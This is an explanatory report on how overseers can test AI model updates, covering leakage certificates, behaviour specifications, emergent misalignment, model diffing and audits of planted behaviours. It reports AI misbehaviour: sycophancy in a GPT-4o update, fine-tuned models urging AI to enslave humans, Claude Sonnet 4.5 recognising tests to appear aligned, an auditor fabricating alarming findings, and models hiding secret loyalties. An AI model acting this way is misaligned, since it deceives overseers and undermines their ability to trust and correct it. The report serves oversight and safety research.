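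In February, Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that required a written analysis of misalignment risks. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had committed to do when it launched the previous version. If a developer carries out the extra review whenever it is unsure whether a trigger has been met, its interpretation of the trigger matters much less. However, the review takes time, which a company under pressure to release may not want to spend.

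California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. The new document describes a level of cyber risk in terms close to the old "High" level. OpenAI writes that it tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment, but it does not attach specific misalignment safeguards to that level. There is no evidence that the company chose this wording because of the dispute, and the Preparedness Framework remains in use. Still, the Midas Project would find it harder to bring the same complaint under the new document, because it contains fewer specific promises.

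Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor the Midas Project's complaint, as Nolan describes it, provides evidence that staff knowingly mislabelled an update. The Grok change bypassed the formal update procedure.

### Behaviour specifications as a reference

A safety framework for catastrophic risks does little to define an ordinary chatbot's core behaviour. Some companies also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they want their models to act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. An overseer can use such a document to judge whether an update has changed a model and whether the change made it better or worse.

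To check an update against a company's specification, a tester takes one principle and writes prompts that a model following it would answer differently from a model that doesn't. The tester runs the baseline and the update on these prompts and has people or another model grade the answers. Suppose 400 prompts each contain a user's bad plan. If the baseline challenges 340 of the plans and the update challenges 220, the share has fallen from 85% to 55%. A company without a specification could call this a friendlier style, but a company whose specification discourages sycophancy has to explain why the model has moved away from it.

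OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, as the company acknowledged after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had tested extensively whether models followed other parts of the Spec, such as the rules on which instructions take priority when they conflict. A specification therefore helps detect a behaviour change only where someone has written tests for the relevant principles.

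Anthropic plans to use its constitution at an earlier stage. It wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution. This could expose a problem before engineers finish the update. It would work best when the conflict is visible in the training material. It would be less suited to a case like GPT-4o, where users' thumbs-up ratings looked harmless but caused problems because of how heavily they were weighted in combination with other changes.

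Testers who use a specification still need a baseline. A model may already break a principle before an update, so a tester who examines only the new version could blame the update for an old fault. A model can also change in ways that matter to a particular customer while staying within the specification. A general document about chatbots is unlikely to cover how the hypothetical hospital's sorter should treat dizziness after a change of medicine, so the hospital has to write that rule itself.

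### When the specification changes

Companies also revise their specifications. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now work out what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026).

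OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations that no rule covers. But a value is harder to test than a detailed rule. Two graders can easily agree on whether an answer exceeds a set length, but they may disagree on whether it shows care. If graders disagree on one answer in ten, a tester will struggle to detect an update that changes one answer in fifty.

A revision to the Spec can also turn a failure into a success, or a success into a failure, without any change to the model. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, so future updates should intentionally bring their behaviour closer to it. An overseer will have to separate these intended changes from accidental ones in the same update.

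One way to detect substantive behaviour changes is to store a copy of the specification with each baseline version and grade every update against both the old text and the new one. If an answer fails under the old text but passes under the new one, the overseer knows that the company accepts it only because the specification was revised. Someone can then check whether the people who approved the revision meant to allow that answer.

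This matters most when the same organisation writes the specification and builds the update. Suppose the hospital's committee had approved the message sorter on the written condition that it mark reports of dizziness after a change of medicine as urgent. The vendor could replace that condition with "follow the nurses' current practice" and describe the edit as a simplification. The data refresh would then pass every test based on the new wording, even though patients who reported dizziness would still wait longer. The committee would need to review the edited sentence as carefully as a new model.

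## Testing whether an update changed only what was declared

An engineer who retrains a model on medical questions usually wants to change its medical answers and nothing else. The FDA's change plans and the EU's exemption for predetermined changes both rely on developers' promises to limit changes in this way, but testing a model against a behaviour specification is not enough to check those promises. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a statistical test for them and measure how often ordinary updates would pass it. Many of the updates they trained changed the model mostly in areas where the developer had promised no change.

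### Committing to a scope before training

The developer first writes down the declared scope, the set of inputs on which it says the update will change behaviour. The scope can be a rule ("questions from these medical exams"), a plain-language description that a fixed language model applies to each input, or a numerical score with a cut-off. The developer then publishes a hash of the text, a short string calculated from it that would be different if even one word changed. This lets the developer keep the scope private during training, while anyone who receives the text later can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited it.

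When the new model is ready, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same sample of traffic. For each input, a program checks whether the two versions made the same decision, such as choosing the same option in a multiple-choice question, which doesn't require knowing which decision was right. The program counts the changed decisions outside the declared scope, and the operator uses that count to calculate an upper bound on how often such changes happen across all traffic outside the scope. If the bound is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the operator can certify the update.

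Usama and Qadir define four quantities:

- The scope mass, *m*, is the share of all traffic that falls inside the declared scope.
- The in-scope change rate is the share of inputs inside the scope on which the decision changed.
- Leakage, *λ*, is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the decision changed.
- Containment, *κ*, is the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the scope.

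The overall change rate is *m* times the in-scope change rate, plus (1 − *m*) times *λ*.

Publishing the hash before training prevents a developer from waiting until afterwards to define the scope as the inputs on which the model changed, which would give any update zero leakage. Declaring every possible input as the scope also gives zero leakage, because nothing is left outside it, but reporting *m* with every certificate exposes this.

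Even with hashing, a developer could cheat by publishing hashes of ten different scopes and later revealing only the most convenient one, so an overseer should accept only one commitment per update. The commitment should also include the limit. Usama and Qadir left the limit out of their hashes and had to compensate by running one of their tests at a stricter error level.

### Where a medical update changed the model

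In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 medical exam questions. They declared the update's scope to be medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the test traffic. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the scope and 9.9% of decisions outside it.

In 10,000 questions with this mix, 1,840 would be medical. The update would change about 407 of the medical answers and about 808 of the other 8,160, or about 12.1% of all answers. Only 33.5% of these changes would be in the declared scope. The rest would be on subjects such as law, science and news, where the developer had promised no change.

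An accuracy test would not have revealed the changes outside the scope. The new model scored 1.1 percentage points higher there than the old one, even though 7.7% of its decisions had switched between right and wrong. These two figures imply that about 4.4% of decisions went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Another 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but a customer who depended on some of the decisions that became wrong would have found new mistakes after an update described as medical.

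A limit on overall change would not work. Changes inside the declared scope alone affected 4.1% of all traffic, so the update would have failed a 2% limit even if nothing outside that scope had changed. A test of whether two models differ at all would reject every useful update.

Models that other developers had fine-tuned and published showed a similar pattern. Usama and Qadir compared ten of them with the original models and found that 6–14% of decisions changed, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. A model adapted to Russian gave different answers to 14.1% of the English questions.

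### How many inputs a certificate needs

Suppose an operator wants to certify that leakage is at most 2%, and accepts a 5% risk of certifying an update that exceeds this limit. If the true leakage were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no changed decision in *n* random inputs would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at *n* = 149. The operator could therefore certify the update if they decided in advance to test 149 inputs and saw no changed decisions.

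Operators tend to watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which gives a bad update many chances to pass. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir rechecked an ordinary statistical bound after every five inputs, and it wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. Their own method uses a confidence sequence, a bound that remains valid no matter how often operators check it. It needs more data. An update with no changes outside its scope passes after 451 out-of-scope inputs, and one that leaks 1% needs a median of 2,340. Another of their tests needs only 172 inputs when there are no changes, but it works only for one limit fixed in advance.

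These are small numbers for a busy service, and the inputs don't need correct answers. The calculation assumes that the inputs are a random sample of the traffic and that nobody used them to train or choose the update. A company that tests four candidate updates on the same inputs and releases the best one must divide its 5% error allowance among the four.

Some decisions change even without an update. Servers process requests in batches, and putting the same request in a different batch can cause tiny rounding differences that flip a nearly tied decision. Rebatching alone changed about 0.7% of the Qwen model's decisions. This noise floor ranged from 0.4% to 1.2% across the six models in the study, so tests on ordinary servers can't certify that leakage is much less than 1%. The medical update's 9.9% was about fourteen times the 0.7% floor.

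### What leaked in the other experiments

The six models were open, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, and the traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. Most of the updates used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Usama and Qadir also tried full fine-tuning, several kinds of reinforcement learning, and methods for editing individual facts.

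Besides the medical update, they trained a legal one, a "policy" update that applied an invented company rule (file science and technology news under "Business"), and an "edit" update that taught the model 400 false facts. The results for LoRA on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model were:

| Update | Traffic in scope (*m*) | Decisions changed in scope | Leakage (*λ*) | Containment (*κ*) | Accuracy change outside scope |
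| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
| Policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |
| Edit | 2.2% | 87.6% | 98.1% | 1.9% | −68.2 points |

The policy update raised the share of science and technology articles filed under "Business" by 83 percentage points, as intended. But more than 90% of the decisions it changed were unrelated to sorting news. This happened because the training questions always listed "Business" as option C and "Science/Technology" as option D, so the model partly learned to choose the letter C. More than 80% of the changed answers outside the update's scope moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9% and the loss of accuracy disappeared.

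The edit update went wrong in a similar way. It trained the new model only on answers the old model treated as false, so the new model learned to avoid whatever the old model would have chosen. Its accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, well below chance.

An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the policy and edit updates. The leakage test adds the most in cases like the medical and legal ones, where the damage and the benefits cancel out.

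Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems was the exception. It leaked only 0.8–2.0% on multiple-choice questions on the Qwen model and on Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model from Meta. But both models could already solve most of the problems, and their accuracy in mathematics rose by at most 1.9 points, so leakage may have been low partly because the updates had little effect overall.

Leakage is hard to avoid by writing a better scope, because an update's subject was almost useless for predicting which other decisions would change. For the medical and legal updates, the old model's uncertainty predicted them much better, since most of the changed decisions had been close calls. A short trial run of the training also predicted the changes well in seven of eight cases. Even with good predictions, a developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to keep leakage down to 5%,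 and an overseer would learn little from such a broad declaration.

### Keeping an update inside its scope

Leakage closely followed a quantity that developers can measure without any correct answers. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. For one question, it is the sum over all answers of

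*p*<sub>old</sub> × ln(*p*<sub>old</sub> / *p*<sub>new</sub>).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities is zero if the probabilities are the same. If the old model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and the new model gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.55), or about 0.045, and the more likely answer changes from A to B.

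Across 256 trained variants, the average KL divergence outside the scope had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the variants identically. A proof by Usama and Qadir partly explains this. It shows that a decision can flip only if the divergence is at least half the square of the gap between the old model's two most probable answers. The minimum is 0.02 for a gap of 20 percentage points, as in the example, and about 0.4 for a gap of 90 points, so a mild update can flip close calls but not confident answers.

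The researchers used this result to reduce leakage with a method called "anchoring". During training, they showed the model unlabelled questions from ordinary traffic and penalised it for moving away from the old model's probabilities. Leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 3.3%, or to 1.4% with a stronger penalty. Leakage from the policy update fell from 7.9% to 1.8% with shuffled options, which is the fairer comparison.

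No LoRA update without anchoring could qualify for even a 5% certificate. Anchored medical, legal and policy updates to Qwen and Llama all qualified after 200 to 1,750 inputs. They qualified again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end.

Anchoring reduced the update's benefit on one model, Qwen. On all 6,277 medical questions in the collection, the ordinary update raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and the anchored versions raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. The much larger policy change survived almost intact. Anchoring also removes helpful side effects along with harmful ones, since both count as leakage. It worked poorly on Mistral 7B, and full fine-tuning needed very small training steps to work. Anchoring still did better than training for less time, shrinking the update or mixing in the old model's answers, which either left too much leakage or removed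 much of the intended change.

There is reason to be cautious about these certificates because anchoring trains the model on something very close to what the audit measures. The researchers kept the anchoring and audit questions separate but drew both at random from the same collection. When they anchored on some subject areas and audited the others, seven of eight runs with the stronger penalty still passed at 5%.

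The format of the questions mattered more than the subject. After mathematics training on the smallest Qwen model, anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced multiple-choice leakage to 1.8%, but the model still gave different answers to 29.4% of short factual questions. A developer that knew the audit's format could therefore pass it with a model whose answers had changed a great deal in other formats. An overseer can reduce this risk by drawing the audit inputs from live use and not telling the developer in advance which ones.

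### Testing whether the changes made results worse

A low leakage figure does not show whether an update made results worse. Measuring that requires correct answers, or labels, which are expensive if a doctor has to supply each one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by leaving out inputs where both versions give the same answer. On those inputs the versions are either both right or both wrong, so the inputs cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy.

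The operator therefore starts by counting how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by as much as 1 percentage point, and the update passes without anyone labelling outputs. If they disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements until the operator can conclude either that accuracy has fallen or that any fall is within the tolerance. Like the leakage test, this test stays valid if the operator checks the results continuously.

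Balachandran tried the test on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed too often for that, the test needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every sampled input. In the main experiment, it caught 98.6% of the deliberately harmful updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points, with no false alarms.

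Labels such as "routine" are unreliable, as one of the harmful updates shows. It compressed a classifier by halving the rank of its weight matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns the classifier can use. An engineer might put this in the same category as storing the weights at lower precision, but the lower-precision versions typically lost no accuracy, while the reduced-rank versions lost a median of 14 points.

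The same update can pass one test and fail the other. The Qwen medical update made the model slightly more accurate outside the declared scope, so with enough labels it would probably pass Balachandran's test there while failing Usama and Qadir's. An overseer could sensibly use the leakage test outside the declared scope, where the developer promised no change, and the labelled test inside it, where the developer promised an improvement.

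In the invented hospital example, the old and new message sorters disagreed on 30 of 1,000 messages. A doctor would need to label at most those 30 to compare the two versions on this sample. But the vendor used the nurses' decisions as labels, and the refresh would pass with those labels.

A leakage test would avoid this problem. Suppose the vendor had declared that the refresh would affect only messages about new drugs and new clinics, and that 100 of the 1,000 messages and 5 of the 30 changes fell within that scope. Leakage would then be 25 of the 900 messages outside the scope, or about 2.8%. The refresh would almost certainly fail with a limit of 2%, but would probably pass with a limit of 5% once the vendor had tested enough messages.

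Balachandran's test also requires staff to decide which disagreements to label before they know the outcomes, a condition that a hospital could easily break. If staff pick a message because the patient complained, the guarantee no longer holds. The language models in the study were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and performed simple classification tasks.

### Open chat, hidden subgroups and rare inputs

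Both tests work best when a program can easily tell whether two decisions are the same. In open-ended chat, a tiny rounding difference early in a reply can change the rest of it. Usama and Qadir sent 2,000 chat prompts through unchanged models in different batches and had a larger language model compare the replies. The substance changed in 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. Ordinary updates changed the substance of clearly more replies, 40–51%, but none of the updates could be certified even at 10%.

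An operator could avoid some of this by making its servers give the same result however they batch requests, or by comparing a narrower decision, such as whether the model refused a request. The certificates mostly extended to written answers to multiple-choice questions, where five of six anchored updates passed at 5% with the confidence sequence.

The experiments also differ greatly from how large companies update their products. Each experimental update had a single purpose and used at most a few thousand training examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes to a chatbot's general style, and it is hard to say what its declared scope would have been.

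Leakage is an average, so it can hide a subgroup in which almost everything has changed. With anchoring, the update that taught 400 false facts to Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall, but it changed 89% of decisions on questions closely related to the edited facts. If an edit changed one person's native language, for instance, a related question would ask about another person's native language. These questions made up 3.6% of the traffic, so they had little effect on the average.

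Usama and Qadir recommend declaring important subgroups in advance and certifying each one separately. This requires more traffic. If messages about dizziness make up 1% of a hospital's messages, collecting 451 of them would take about 45,000 messages.

Random sampling is even weaker against rare changes. Suppose an update changes the model's behaviour on 1 input in 10,000. A test of 451 random inputs has only about a 4% chance (1 − 0.9999<sup>451</sup>) of including an affected one. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 30,000 inputs. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce the changed behaviour about a thousand times a day. Even finding one case would not block a 2% certificate, because leakage of 0.01% is far below the limit. To find such a change, a tester has to suspect which inputs trigger it and try them deliberately.

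### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

In most of these experiments, leakage meant a different answer to an exam question, but narrow training can have stranger effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. On subjects unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. A declared scope of "programming requests" would not have covered any of these changes.

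The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions the researchers had selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Later research has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less universal than it first appeared. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models trained to reason before answering. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

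The misalignment also tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in those examples.

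Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause is still in dispute. They also warn that any single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. Their benchmark resembles a leakage test, because they remove questions on the training subject and compare the model's answers to the remaining questions before and after fine-tuning. But they score eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For nearly all of their training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, which helps separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general. Across eight open models, they found that two models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

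Most narrow updates probably have much smaller side effects. When Usama and Qadir sent 720 unsafe requests to models with the ordinary medical update, the models changed whether they refused in 1.4–2.1% of cases, against a noise floor of 0.3–1.0%. But an overseer cannot rule out a serious side effect by looking at an update's purpose or training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data that passes screening can still make a model misaligned, so screening the data cannot replace testing the trained model.

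The test questions also have to give the model a chance to misbehave. A model that had become willing to deceive people might still answer multiple-choice questions about contract law exactly as before, so it would pass a leakage test made up of such questions. The overseer would need to add questions that a misaligned model would probably answer differently, and report those results separately.

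## Comparing how a model works before and after an update

Two versions of a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a patient writes to the invented hospital to report dizziness after a change of medicine and complain about a delayed appointment. The old sorter marks the message as urgent because of the dizziness, and the new one because of the appointment. A leakage test would count this decision as unchanged, and the problem would appear only when somebody wrote about dizziness alone. Caputo's "reasoning" factor covers such changes, but an overseer has to find out what each version relies on to apply it.

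A model can also do well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, describes Anthropic's pre-release evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers identified internal activity linked to recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. An overseer who compared only test scores would have credited the new version with an improvement that came at least partly from recognising the tests.

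### Subtracting one version's attributions from the other's

For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, an overseer can start with feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature of an input, such as a patient's age, contributed to the decision. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, calculate attributions for both versions of a model and subtract the old ones from the new. They calculate each feature's attribution by replacing its value with a typical one from the training data and recording how far the model's score for the chosen category falls. They use the same replacement value and category for both versions so that any difference comes from the models rather than the measurement.

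Here are some invented numbers for the message about dizziness and a delayed appointment. In the old version, removing the mention of dizziness lowers the urgency score by 2.0, and removing the mention of the appointment lowers it by 0.2. In the new version, the drops are 0.3 and 1.9. The differences are −1.7 and +1.7, so the model's reliance on these two details has shifted by 3.4 in total, even if the score itself is the same.

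Hemmat and Fatemi use two measures to connect these shifts to changes in output. Behaviour-Attribution Coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across test inputs, between the total size of the attribution shift and the size of the change in score. It is close to 1 if attributions shifted most on the inputs whose scores changed most. Delta Conservation Error (DCE) measures whether the attribution differences add up to the change in score. In the example, the differences of −1.7 and +1.7 add up to zero and the score did not change, so the error is zero.

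The researchers tested this on 45 pairs of small classifiers, covering five types of model and three standard datasets. In one pair, they limited the depth of the decision trees in a model that classified breast tumours. The BAC was 0.94, so the attributions shifted most where the scores changed most. But the DCE was 62, compared with an average total shift of 79, so the attribution differences were far from adding up to the changes in score. This can happen when features interact, because the method removes them one at a time. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend checking such results with a different attribution method.

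Five pairs had a DCE of exactly zero. Three of these differed only in how a classifier searched for similar examples, which affects its speed but not its answers, so those three zeros confirm little more than that the arithmetic is correct.

As a rule of thumb, Hemmat and Fatemi would investigate an update if attributions shifted substantially and the BAC was below 0.2. If the BAC was above 0.6 and accuracy improved, they would go ahead after a short human check. The second rule is too lenient for a safety decision. A high BAC shows that reliance and output changed together, which would also happen if the model had learned something harmful, and the hospital's refresh improved measured accuracy too. The thresholds are meant for data with 13 to 64 features, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to language models.

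### A transition report on a medical update

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose that developers write a "transition report" on an update. It records which behaviour changed, where in the network the change appears, what evidence supports this, and what remains unknown. A release committee could read it before approving the update, and an investigator could consult it after an incident.

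Their worked example uses a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, which they deliberately fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They gave the old and new versions 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations, and a program searched the answers for phrases that recommend urgent care. The share of answers with such a phrase fell from 29.0% (27 prompts) to 10.8% (10 prompts). This drop of 18.3 percentage points exceeds the 10-point threshold the researchers had set for a shift worth explaining, although the 95% confidence interval, from 8.6 to 29.0 points, extends below that threshold. Three training runs with different random seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%.

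The researchers then looked for the change inside the network. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The two versions had similar activations in the early layers and differed most at layer 22 of 24. Rewording the prompts gave almost the same pattern. This doesn't show that the differences at layer 22 caused the change in behaviour, because activations can differ without affecting the answer.

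The researchers tested for an effect with activation patching. They ran both versions on the same prompt and copied the old version's activations at layer 22 into the new version as it wrote each part of its answer, changing nothing else. If the old behaviour returns, the copied activations account for at least part of the change. They also trained a placebo model the same way as the new version, but on correct medical advice.

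| Model | Urgent-care advice | What the result helps to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 29.0% | |
| New version | 10.8% | |
| Placebo | 36.6% (not significantly different from the old version) | That any medical fine-tuning would have caused the fall |
| New version with old activations at layer 22 | 22.6% | That the last two layers caused the whole fall |
| New version with old activations at layer 3 | 7.5% | That copying old activations into any layer would help |
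| Old version with new activations at layer 22 | 10.8% | That patching simply makes urgent advice more likely |

Patching at layer 22 recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Ciaperoni and colleagues correctly conclude that this layer is causally involved, but the finding is weaker than it sounds, because the activations there contain the results of all the earlier layers and only two layers remain to alter them. They note that patching the final layer of a model trivially reproduces the old answers, so patching this late was always likely to restore much of the old behaviour. Patching the placebo at layer 22 moved its rate to 28.0%, also close to the old version's. Layer 3 is a weak comparison because the two versions barely differ there, so patching it changes little. The experiment shows that much of the change has happened by layer 22, but it does not show where the change begins.

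The method was harder to apply to three larger models, with 4 to 14 billion weights. The original similarity measure pointed to the last layer in all of them, so the researchers switched to an adjusted measure. For one model, patching the layer this measure identified produced garbled answers, so they used the next-best layer. For another, the adjusted measure still pointed to the last layer, so they chose the third-to-last. Patching still moved all three models' answers towards the old ones. But an overseer reading a transition report should ask how many layers and measures the developer tried before choosing the ones it reported.

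The placebo is probably the most useful part of the design, and it can help even without access to a model's internals. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the version trained on bad medical advice hardly changed its recommendations. The placebo, a version trained on creative writing, showed no significant increase either, so the evidence does not tie the lost sensitivity to the medical training.

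To connect the change to the training data, the researchers also searched for the training examples that would push the model most strongly towards one of its bad answers. The top example describes shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, and advises relaxing and delaying care. A developer can remove such examples and retrain. The report lists the point in training when the shift began as an open question. It presents the 18-point fall as evidence on whether the update is a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, but leaves that decision to a legal assessment.

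### Finding features that only one version has

Ciaperoni and colleagues began by choosing a behaviour to measure. Model diffing is a group of methods for finding internal differences between models without choosing a behaviour first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to how software developers review the lines that changed between two versions instead of rereading the whole program.

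Researchers compare two versions of a neural network by looking for "features", because a network has no lines to compare as code does. Features are patterns of activation that seem to correspond to a concept such as medical risk. One tool for finding them is a crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both versions at once. It learns one set of features for both, and how strongly each version represents each feature. If a feature is strong in the new version and almost absent from the old one, the update may have added it.

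*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that an apparent difference between two models can arise partly from how researchers trained the dictionary. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature to appear. One way to check is to retrain the dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately, to see which change introduces the feature. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a feature and watch how the model's behaviour changes. According to the second review, Wang and colleagues used such interventions in their study of emergent misalignment to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour.

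Crosscoders have had trouble with narrow updates, which change only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) altered the training to favour features that differ between versions. In tests on 10 models with planted changes, it found features responsible for the new behaviour, but did only as well as methods that use no feature dictionary. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes a simpler approach, comparing the scores that the two versions give to possible next words and collecting the words that the update made more likely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that language models given an ordinary comparison task could compete with the specialised methods. A company should therefore try the simpler methods first.

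### Searching for planted changes

The fairest way to test these methods is to plant a change in a model and have an auditor look for it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or to keep a word secret.

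The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted change, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into related words. They also added an amplified version to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made the model write text resembling its training data. Even when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model trained on cake facts began writing about baking methods.

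An AI agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. With these results and five chances to question both versions, it identified the general subject or nature of the change in 91% of the models. Agents that could only chat with the two versions managed 39%, even with 50 chances. Both kinds of agent did worse at describing the change in detail. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for its description in 30% of cases, and the chat-only agent did so in 1%.

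These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a commercial update. The planted changes were narrow, and the traces seem to come from training repeatedly on one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a score above 2. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none. An update that combines many improvements, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o, would be much closer to this harder case. A developer could also mix in unrelated data to hide a narrow change, although in some models this weakened the change itself.

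All 33 models contained a planted change, so the 91% does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless update. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, studied false alarms in an auditor that questions models. When they rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 for alarming findings or for naming a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing planted, which made up half of the training in the best version. That version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and its audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. An overseer should likewise include some updates known to be harmless when testing any method for comparing versions.

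Auditors also find some planted behaviours much more easily than others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked. An auditing agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Its success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and extra training against revealing the behaviour made it harder to find. A success rate from one set of planted changes may therefore be a poor predictor of success on the next update.

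### How far an overseer can rely on internal evidence

Most of these methods need the weights of both versions, so the developer has to keep the baseline and give the overseer access to it. Even with access, two teams may get different results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes this happening when different teams mapped the features of the same model. Features with clear names also turned out to be vague. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

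Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to put activations into words and another to reconstruct the activations from those words. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true explanations, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. An overseer should expect a developer to do the same.

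In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has been investigating why models misbehaved, for example in recent cybersecurity incidents. Lindsey says the company still has to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect activations directly, as well as deploy them, so an overseer should not treat their output as settled evidence. These monitors are increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and an overseer who reads only a model's words may miss more with each new version.

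AI may eventually do much of this work. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small model's weights that the model had been trained to play the video game Pong. The models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than itself, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, expects that fully understanding the largest models will take much longer.

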